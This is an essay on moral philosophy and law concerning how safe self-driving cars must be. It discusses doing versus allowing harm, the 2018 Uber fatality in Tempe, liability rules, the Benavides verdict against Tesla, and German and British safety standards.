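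A car that drives over a pedestrian clearly meets the test for doing harm. Its wheels turn, it moves forward and it hits her. The car also does not brake, which is a negative fact, but the chain from the car to her death is complete without it. Whether the software detected her doesn't matter either, so a crash in which the car failed to detect someone is a case of doing harm, although engineers would naturally describe it as a failure. If the same car sat at the kerb while a lorry ran her over, its only connection to her death would be the negative fact that it was not in the way.

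It is harder to say whether a person does harm through the car. Quinn thought that someone does harm through an object if they control it and intend what it does. On this view, the rescuer on the train does harm through it, because they could pull the cord but want the train to keep going for the sake of the five. Woollard thinks this is the wrong test. Suppose someone sees a log rolling towards an enemy and could easily block it with a stone, but leaves it alone because they want the enemy hurt. They have control and a bad intention, but they only allow the harm. A bad intention isn't necessary either, since the driver too frightened to swerve still does harm. Woollard thinks the test should be whether we identify the person with the object, as we do with drivers and ordinary cars.

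*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her 2015 book, argues that her account cannot explain some clear cases of doing harm. This problem matters less for judging the collision itself than for judging the car's maker, who is connected to the collision by a much longer chain of events.

### Rachels's bathtub and Kagan's challenge

James Rachels attacked the moral distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that typical killings are worse only because of their other features.

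Philosophers have answered him in several ways. Scott Hill doubts that the cases match, because Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, while Smith could not have merely let the boy die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones. Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill Smith or Jones if that would bring the boy back to life. She thinks we could kill Smith but not Jones, which suggests that the two are not equal. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, points out that a factor may matter in some situations and not in others, so even if killing and letting die were equally bad in the bathtub, that would not prove they are equally bad everywhere.

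Quinn's reply is the most useful here because it works even if Smith and Jones are equally bad. He held that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which does not make every unjustified killing worse than every unjustified letting die. His example is the right to privacy. The police can enter a home on grounds that would not be good enough for a neighbour, but a break-in without good grounds is at least as bad when the police do it. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so comparing them cannot show how much justification each act would need. A safety bar also concerns justification, because it sets how many lives a system must save before anyone may put it on the road. Setting it does not require judging how wicked the system's maker is.

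Kagan's challenge is to find an account of the distinction that both fits our judgements and shows why it matters. Two simple tests fail because they count some cases of letting die as killing. Under the first, an agent kills the victim if the victim would have lived had the agent never existed. Kagan imagines a prince who squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, the king, refuses his plea for food. Had the king never existed, the prince would have taken the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him, though he clearly only let him die. Under the second test, an agent kills the victim if the victim would have lived had the agent behaved differently. But then anyone who watches a swimmer drown when they could have helped has killed the swimmer, and the distinction disappears.

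Woollard's test gives the right answer about the king, whose only link to the death is that he did not give away his own food. It also suggests why the difference matters, since a complete chain is an intrusion on another person. But it will persuade only those who already accept that people's claim to their own bodies can override the greater needs of others, which consequentialists deny. Psychologists have offered other explanations for our reactions to cases like Push, which would weaken the examples but not the argument about bodies.

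### What changes when a machine acts

A pedestrian's body belongs to her whether a person or a computer is driving the car that hits her. This doesn't prove that she has a right against the computer, because her body also belongs to her when lightning strikes it, and lightning doesn't violate anyone's rights. Woollard argues that a right against lightning would either be meaningless or require other people to shelter her. A right not to be run over by self-driving cars has neither problem, because people can build the cars to respect it. Philosophers dispute whether self-driving cars are moral agents, but Woollard thinks society may extend the constraint against doing harm to cover them even if they are not. Society has arguably already done this with ordinary cars.

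According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm also thinks that a machine can violate a victim's moral status, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine, which has no experiences. Scheffler's explanation would then give the car no reason to stop, though it would still apply to the car's designers.

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves go further in a paper that Woollard discusses. They think that machines are not agents and that only the results of what machines do can be good or bad, so the best world would be one in which machines behaved like perfect consequentialists. But they don't conclude that we should build such machines, because deploying a machine to kill someone seems wrong in much the same way as killing that person oneself. So even on their view, there may be a duty to build a car that stops.

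Both the machine and a human driver have to stop for the trapped pedestrian, and nothing so far requires the machine to be safer than the human.

### The permission an empty car lacks

If an empty self-driving car were in Bob's place in Non-Interpose, it could stop the boulder rolling towards Victor by driving into its path. Bob was free to refuse because he would have died saving Victor. The car has no life to lose, and no body that belongs to it in the way Bob's belongs to him. Following Christian List, Woollard finds it plausible that machines without consciousness can have only those rights that serve the interests of beings who matter in themselves. It is hard to see who would benefit from the car having a right to let Victor die.

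The owner would lose a car, but the freedom to withhold property is much weaker than the freedom to withhold one's own body. Woollard thinks that someone can even be obliged to drive a heart attack victim to hospital when doing so would seriously damage their car. Meeting the requirement also takes programmers little extra work. They have to program some response to a rolling boulder anyway, and "drive into its path" need not take more work than "stay where you are".

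Geoff Keeling had judged a similar case differently in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). He imagines a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car can brake, and the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be "too demanding". He uses the case against the view that avoiding harm is all that matters in a collision, which would require the car to kill the motorcyclist.

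Woollard agrees that more than the amount of harm matters, but questions whether the requirement is too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is wrong, but if it is, the reason is what it does to him, not that it asks too much of the car. If killing him is permissible, a human driver might still be free to refuse to do something so terrible, but that exemption doesn't apply to an empty car. Programmers, owners and users could reasonably object if they might be blamed for an unjust killing, or if engineers could not teach a car to kill in such a case without making it dangerous at other times. Where neither problem arises, Woollard thinks a society could let empty cars onto the road only if they are designed to minimise traffic deaths whenever possible.

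The argument changes again when the car has a passenger. If the car drives itself into the boulder's path, it carries her into danger for someone else's sake. She isn't being asked to do anything, so her freedom to refuse a sacrifice is not at stake. Woollard thinks the permission that protected Bob becomes a constraint that protects the passenger.

| What could stop the boulder | Cost of stopping it | What follows on Woollard's account |
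|---|---|---|
| Bob, driving his own car | Bob's life | Bob may refuse |
| A self-driving car with a passenger | The passenger's life | A constraint protects the passenger from the car |
| An empty self-driving car | A car | Society may require the car to stop the boulder |

This argument supports holding some machines to a stricter standard than people, but it concerns rescues, not how often a machine may make mistakes. Suppose the fleet that kills 60 people a year where human drivers kill 100 could also save five people a year by using its empty cars to block runaway vehicles. Woollard's argument gives a regulator reason to insist that the cars be programmed to do so, but not to reject the fleet because 60 deaths are too many, or to leave the roads to human drivers, who would be free to refuse the most dangerous of those rescues.

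The two standards could conflict. A car that tries to rescue people will sometimes misread the scene and ram somebody who was in no danger, so a regulator who demanded more rescues might also get more of these harmful errors.

The permission is missing because nobody is in the car, so its absence has less to do with AI than it first appears. A person steering an empty car by remote control would not be risking their life either, and would have no better reason than the computer to avoid damaging the car.

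### Whether the constraint covers the maker

A company that sells enough self-driving cars can predict that some of them will kill people. It does not want anyone to die, and the deaths do not help it achieve its goals. According to the doctrine of double effect, a principle associated with Catholic moral thought, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause that harm intentionally. If the constraint against doing harm covered only intended harm, it would not apply to these deaths.

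Foot gives two examples to suggest that the rule against doing harm covers more than intended harm. Merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous are murderers, even though they don't intend the deaths. Supporters of double effect can agree, because making a living doesn't excuse killing people. Her other example is harder for them to explain. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect of saving lives, but Foot still thinks it would be wrong to make the gas.

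But Foot also starts from the thought that a country may raise its level of education even if statistics predict that more people will kill themselves as a result. Predictable deaths, then, do not always make a policy wrong. A fleet of self-driving cars is like the fumes in that it kills people physically, without any choice by the victims. It is also like the education policy, because statistics can predict how many people it will kill but not who they will be.

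Woollard (2013) notes that we don't usually say someone has done harm if the chain of events leading to it runs wholly through another person's independent will, or depends on a series of unlikely coincidences. Makers of ordinary cars can often appeal to the first condition, because a driver comes between the factory and the crash. The maker of a self-driving car has removed that driver, which is a reason to judge it more strictly than the maker of an ordinary car, but not yet a reason to require the self-driving car to be safer than a human driver.

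The constraint cannot cover every harm that someone's actions lead to. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that many everyday actions have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee. If the constraint applied to all of them, they argue, we should try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. The same actions also have unforeseeable benefits, but these don't solve the problem because, as *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports their reply, doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. Defenders of the constraint therefore have to limit it, and one way is Unruh's condition about risk in advance. Even without that condition, a maker could not dismiss the deaths its cars will cause as remote and unforeseeable, because it can estimate them before the cars go on sale.

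It also matters whether a death comes from the car's design or from an error. In the hospital case, the car works as its makers intended. If they program it to drive on, they have decided in advance that a trapped pedestrian will die, and the constraint can forbid that. The 60 deaths in the fleet example happen because cars fail to do what their makers intended. A flat ban on fatal errors would rule out every car, including those with human drivers, so for errors the constraint can only make the deaths harder to justify. Known defects fall between these two cases. A company that knew its cars often failed to detect people in wheelchairs at dusk, and kept selling them unchanged, would be behaving rather like the oil merchants.

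In justifying deaths from the car's errors, the maker is more like the bystander in Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem, who can pull a switch to turn a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The maker is not in the position of Foot's tram driver, because the people whom human drivers kill are not the maker's victims. Many philosophers think the bystander may pull the switch, though Thomson herself decided in 2008 that it was wrong. Kamm adds a case with five people on each track, in which the bystander clearly must not pull it.

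The first judgement implies that the harm weight *w* is below 5, and Kamm's implies that it is above 1. If *w* is above 1, a maker would have no justification for replacing human drivers with cars that killed just as many people, most of them different people. That supports a stricter bar for the maker, but not a precise one. The fleet that kills 60 instead of 100 is acceptable only if *w* is below about 1.67, and the trolley cases don't settle whether it is. The comparison also favours the maker, because the trolley was already rolling, while self-driving cars bring dangers of their own. Most people reject cutting up a healthy patient for organs to save five others, which would put *w* above 5, so there may be no single weight for all the ways of doing harm.

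The maker's responsibility continues after the cars are on the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Jason Hanna, in which a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing, though she is not killing him at that moment. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an innocent person to reach him in time. A company that discovers a deadly fault in cars it has already sold is in a similar position, although it did not intend any harm. Its duty to recall those cars is stronger than its duty to prevent road deaths in general.

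### The driver who switches

If riding in a self-driving car counts as doing the harm the car does, someone who would otherwise drive is in the same position as Foot's tram driver, and her harm weight is 1. If riding does not count as doing harm, she stops endangering others by her own acts when she switches. On either view, she has a reason to switch once the car is safer than she is.

Awkwardly, the second view would also give her a reason to switch to a car that drives slightly more dangerously than she does. The switch would put more people at risk, but she would no longer be the one endangering them. Ingmar Persson finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone's. The charge seems fair here, because her clear conscience would not help a pedestrian hit by the car.

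It is more plausible that users share responsibility for the danger they bring onto the road. Antti Kauppinen, whose view Woollard discusses, argues that users are responsible for creating risky situations, so self-driving cars should shift risk from bystanders to the people inside. Woollard thinks it is more complicated than that, but suggests that this responsibility may be part of why we count users as doing what their cars do. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* also uses Foot's distinction to separate involved from uninvolved people, and argues that this is better than only minimising harm.

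The argument for switching does not apply to everyone who might order a ride. A teenager who would otherwise have stayed at home adds to the risk pedestrians face. But if the car is safer than a new driver, she endangers them less than she would by getting a licence and driving the same route, and few people think the rule against doing harm forbids her to drive.

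## The 2018 Uber crash and who answers for a machine's error

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down. It was the first death involving an automated test car.

Many people feel that machines should be held to a stricter standard than people, as a person can answer for a mistake and a machine is only a tool. Herzberg's death is a good test of that idea because a person, a machine and a company all contributed to it.

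### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
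|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
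| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a record of her positions would have shown that. But each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39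 mph. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds out would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

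Vasquez looked down towards the centre console 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said this phone was on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

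The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At the car's speed, a driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked firmly would have needed less than 200 feet to stop. One crash cannot establish an error rate, but software that made no allowance for jaywalkers would have struggled to meet even a safety bar set at the level of human drivers. The case for requiring a human supervisor in such a car therefore does not depend on a stricter bar for AI.

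### Vasquez's conviction and Uber's escape

The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed videos of its operators, although its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs.

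Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention, which safety researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of this complacency and found that Uber had not done enough to guard against it.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in a neighbouring county. In a letter returning the case, Polk (2019) reported "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay for the victims'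 economic losses. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, because with only one operator in the car a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", as NHPR reported.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test. Uber resumed testing nine months later in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

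The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The description only partly fits Vasquez, who had little control over the software's design but could have watched the road.

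### Between a person and an earthquake

In the paper that Woollard discusses, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves describe a "continuum of agency" that runs from things a responsible agent does on purpose to natural disasters such as earthquakes. They place autonomous machines nearer to the earthquakes. They deny that machines are agents, because an agent must be able to act intentionally, that is, for a reason. This requires a belief, a desire or some similar attitude, which they think only conscious beings have. Machines are not conscious, at least for the immediate future, so nobody can sensibly blame them.

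Christian List rejects the step about consciousness. He draws on work about corporations, which some philosophers hold morally responsible because of how they process information and make decisions, whether or not they are conscious. List thinks that by this standard self-driving cars already have beliefs and desires, and that engineers could feasibly build cars that make moral judgements and bear responsibility for what they do. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders require much less of a moral agent. They count a machine as one if its actions have results that people care about, so even a program that handles email can qualify. They call such machines accountable, but they don't think this makes them morally responsible.

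Uber's test car would not have met List's condition for responsibility. One might say it believed a bicycle was ahead, but it could not judge whether a risk to the person pushing the bicycle was justified. Engineers had made that judgement when they decided how readily the car should brake.

Nyholm treats cases like this as humans and machines acting together. If people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, he thinks the machine acts under their supervision and they are responsible for what it does, much as a team's leader is responsible for the team's work. In Tempe, control was divided. Vasquez could steer or brake at any moment, but she could not change how the software treated people away from crosswalks, and the engineers who could were not in the car. Nyholm's view would spread responsibility between Vasquez and the engineers, which fits the NTSB's findings better than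 the criminal case did.

If Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right that a self-driving car is only a tool, one reason for leniency disappears. We limit what we demand of drivers partly out of fairness to them, since nobody can always stay alert, and a tool has no claim to fair treatment. But this gives us no reason to prefer human drivers who kill more people. Banning a self-driving fleet differs from banning a toaster that sometimes catches fire, because people would replace the fleet with their own driving, not with a safer product. The ban would save lives only if they drove more safely than the fleet would have.

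If List is right about future cars, they would be agents too, so the contrast between agents and tools cannot support a stricter bar for them either. A defender of the stricter bar therefore needs a more specific difference between how people and machines fail.

### Excuses for drivers and for engineers

Most people would be inclined to excuse a driver who is startled by a child running into the road and swerves the wrong way. An engineer who had written the same swerve into a car's software couldn't use fright as an excuse, because they would have had months to think about it.

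Uber was more blameworthy than a startled driver would have been, because it had plenty of time to plan for jaywalkers. It trained its operators to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and the operators routinely met real ones. Yet its engineers did not account for jaywalkers when they designed the software. They changed the software after the crash, and according to Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented it.

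A driver's excuse reduces how much we blame the driver, but not the harm to the victim, so it doesn't by itself justify a regulator in requiring machines to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A pedestrian would have good reason to prefer a lower risk from a badly designed car to a higher risk from drivers with good excuses.

Too few fatal crashes are also excusable for the argument to work. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error, such as driving while drunk, distracted or tired. A drunk driver had time to decide not to drive, and a tired one could usually have stopped. In the earlier example, the fleet kills 60 people a year where human drivers kill 100. Even if deaths from excusable errors counted for nothing, more than 40 of the 100 would have to be excusable for human drivers to do better than the fleet.

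Not every design error is careless. A car that brakes more readily for possible hazards will also brake more often for hazards that don't exist, and sudden braking can cause crashes. Engineers have to accept some missed hazards and some false alarms, however long they think about it. Some faults also appear only in situations that nobody on the design team imagined.

But makers have a duty to fix faults they know about or could easily find. Suppose 20 of the fleet's 60 deaths come from a known fault that a cheap update would remove. The maker should have to install the update, even though the fleet is already much safer than human drivers. If nobody knows how to prevent any of the 60 deaths, the argument is no reason to reject the fleet. So the argument supports requiring only the lowest error rate that makers can reasonably achieve, which has no fixed relation to how well people drive.

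### When nobody can fairly take the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself, its makers cannot fully predict what it will do after it has learned, and its users cannot control it closely enough. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

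Vasquez should have been watching the road, and people at Uber had chosen to design software that did not account for jaywalkers, to limit the car's automatic braking and to send operators out alone. Herzberg's death therefore did not leave a gap of this kind. The difficulty was that many people had contributed to the death and only Vasquez was prosecuted.

A true gap in responsibility is easier to imagine in a car with no operator. Its makers could test it thoroughly and follow every standard, and it could still kill someone because of a pattern in its training data that no engineer could have spotted. The victim's family may want someone to admit fault or accept punishment, but nobody deserves blame or punishment. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap and warns that people may respond by looking for a scapegoat.

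Suppose this makes a death worse than it would otherwise be. A harm weight above 1 might then be justified, and we can work out how much worse such a death would have to be. Let *V* be the badness of a death and *G* the additional badness if nobody can answer for it. If a responsible driver stands behind all 100 deaths from human driving and nobody answers for any of the fleet's 60, the fleet is worse only when

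60 × (V + G) > 100 × V

So *G* must be more than two-thirds of *V*, meaning that having nobody to blame would have to be more than two-thirds as bad as the death itself.

Human driving leaves gaps too, which raises the threshold. A driver may have an unforeseeable seizure, die in the crash, or flee and never be found. If nobody can answer for 30 of the 100 deaths, replacing the drivers prevents 40 deaths but raises the number for which nobody answers from 30 to 60. For the fleet to be worse, *G* would then have to exceed 1.33 *V*, so having nobody to blame for a death would have to be worse than the death itself. If nobody can answer for 60 or more of the deaths under human driving, the fleet cannot be worse on these terms.

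Assigning responsibility better would deal with the problem more directly than a stricter bar would. A government could require every fleet to have a named company that must investigate each death, explain it to the family and pay compensation. Nyholm proposes designing machines so that people keep enough control over them to be responsible for what they do, although Woollard points out that this works only if makers build them that way. Compensation alone may not satisfy a family that wants someone punished, but neither would a stricter bar, because it reduces deaths without making anyone answer for those that still happen.

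### Who profits from the risk

Herzberg was not Uber's customer and had not agreed to take part in its tests. Uber stood to gain from the tests, and it put more cars on the road by halving the crew in each one. It seems unfair for a company to gain from a risk while strangers bear the losses.

In ordinary driving, too, commuters gain from a risk that pedestrians bear, and haulage and taxi companies profit from it. If profit justified a stricter bar, the bar would apply to a delivery company with human drivers as much as to one with self-driving vans, and it would not apply to a self-driving ambulance run by a charity.

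The complaint about unfairness supports compensation more clearly than it supports a stricter safety bar. If a company had to pay for the harm its cars cause, strangers would no longer subsidise its profits, at least financially. The company would also have a reason to make the cars safer whenever an improvement cost less than the damages it would prevent. The error rate would probably fall, without anyone having to decide in advance how much safer than people the cars must be.

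Money cannot fully make up for a death, so pedestrians could reasonably ask not only for a promise of compensation but also that the cars put them at no greater risk than human drivers do. This standard applies to pedestrians separately, so that gains for passengers cannot hide losses for people on foot. A fleet that made pedestrians safer as well as passengers would meet it, even if its owner became very rich.

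### Careless drivers and defective products

The law already treats people and products differently. A driver is *negligent* if she fails to drive as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. If she hits a child who ran out too late for any careful driver to stop, she is not negligent and usually owes nothing. The standard makes little allowance for personal weaknesses, and courts generally hold a learner to the same level of care as a competent driver. A driver who ignores her tiredness and falls asleep at the wheel is negligent, but a first, unforeseeable seizure usually does not count as negligence.

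In a *product liability* case, the question is whether the product was defective. If a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc, the maker is liable for the resulting injuries even if it took every possible care. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker can also be liable for inadequate warnings.

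Suppose a self-driving car hits a child whom no human driver could have avoided, but a different braking program would have stopped the car in time. A human driver would owe nothing, while the car's maker might have to pay. Holding the maker liable seems right if the other program was inexpensive and created no new dangers, because the victim's lawyers can point to something the maker should have done. The law can therefore hold a machine to a higher standard than a person in the same crash.

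Herzberg's case would have fitted product liability awkwardly, because Uber was testing the car and had not sold it to anyone. But a negligence claim against Uber would have raised similar questions about design. Courts sometimes judge precautions by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a second operator cost $60,000 a year and removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a death valued at $10 million. The expected saving would be $100,000, so it would be negligent to send out one operator alone. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows how a court can ask for more safety without comparing the car with a human driver.

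### Abbott's reasonable computer

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott thinks that stricter liability for machines discourages people from adopting safer ones. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) he proposed that if a maker can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's accidents by the negligence standard. They would compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done, without examining its design, and the maker would pay if the machine did worse.

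The effect on costs can be large. Suppose drivers have to pay for only a share *q* of the deaths they cause, because the rest involve no negligence, while a maker has to pay for every death its cars cause. Using *a* for deaths caused by the cars and *h* for deaths caused by human drivers, the cars will cost less in damages only if

a < q × h

This is the same condition as a harm weight of 1/*q*. If drivers pay for half of the deaths they cause, *w* is 2, and the fleet that kills 60 people has to pay more than the drivers who kill 100. A liability rule can therefore have the same effect as a stricter safety bar, even if no regulator chose one. The real gap is smaller because victims still have to prove a design defect. A fleet that saves on drivers' wages may be able to afford the damages anyway. Under Abbott's rule, if courts also found fault in half of the fleet's fatal crashes, its owner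 would pay for 30 deaths and the drivers for 50.

Once machines are generally safer than people, Abbott thinks courts should reverse the comparison and judge people by what a reasonable machine would have done. A driver who hit a pedestrian whom a typical self-driving car would have avoided would then be negligent, even if she had been as careful as a person can be.

Abbott's rule would not have protected Uber. Its test car had not been shown to be safer than a reasonable person, and a careful driver with a clear view of the pedestrian for more than five seconds would probably have avoided her. The rule would matter most in cases like that of the child whom only a better braking program could have saved. The child's family would get nothing from the maker, just as they would get nothing from a careful human driver. Abbott can say that this treats equal conduct equally, but the maker could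 have compensated the family and spread the cost over every ride, which a single driver without insurance cannot do. A public compensation fund could pay the family and keep the rule's incentive to replace human drivers, provided it also paid the victims of careful human drivers.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The Tesla was not self-driving, and McGee was responsible for driving it.

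In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless put a third of the blame on Tesla. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury found that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) describes the verdict as plaintiffs' first major victory against Tesla over a death involving Autopilot. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

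Like Vasquez, McGee was supposed to be watching the road and was not. Arizona prosecutors treated Vasquez's inattention as a crime, while the Florida jury treated McGee's as partly caused by the manufacturer. The two outcomes are compatible because criminal and civil cases have different tests and standards of proof, and a civil jury can divide the blame.

The jury's award of punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, does not by itself support a higher harm weight. Punitive damages punish conduct that a jury finds especially bad, and juries can award them against careless people and companies in cases that have nothing to do with AI. The jury did not have to decide whether cars on Autopilot crash more or less often than other cars. A company could owe damages for a badly designed feature even if that feature saved lives overall, and could be told to improve it without having to withdraw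 it.

Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and its allies filed a brief asking the court to throw the verdict out (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). They argue that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

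## German and British rules on how safe self-driving cars must be

A government that licenses self-driving cars has to decide in advance how much harm it will accept from them, whereas courts judge a crash after it has happened. Germany and Britain have both given official answers, but each compares the cars with a different kind of driver.

### Germany's positive balance of risks

In 2016 the German transport minister asked 14 people to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Rule 2 allows the state to license the cars only if doing so promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", or "a positive balance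 of risks". Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes that the commission's report paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

Any reduction in harm meets this test. A fleet that killed 99 people where human drivers kill 100 would pass, so the harm weight is 1. But the commission also wanted the cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and makers to keep improving cars they had already sold. A maker with a licensed fleet could therefore still be at fault for failing to make a cheap repair.

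When a car can no longer avoid an accident, Rule 9 says it is "prohibited to offset victims against one another", so the car may not kill one person to save several. The commission also called every killing by a self-driving car a wrong, which seems hard to reconcile with licensing a fleet that will kill 60 people a year. It answered by comparing the cars with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but a maker who took every reasonable precaution is not liable for it. The commission therefore accepted that a small fall in total harm can justify a fleet whose errors will kill people, even though it ruled out deliberately sacrificing someone to save any number of others.

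Rule 9 also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which looks like offsetting. In an interview, TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission defended the distinction between the two. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save more people on the ground. The state can identify the passengers on that plane, whereas someone who programs a car writes a general rule without knowing whom it will harm. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

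### Britain's careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires Britain's transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should achieve safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and allowing them should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The transport secretary cannot authorise any self-driving car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement and it has taken effect. The government published a draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) in June 2026, took comments until 9 September, and has promised to publish a response. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives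 the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. Wolmar's *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) reported in October that a couple of dozen cars were on test in the capital, all with safety drivers.

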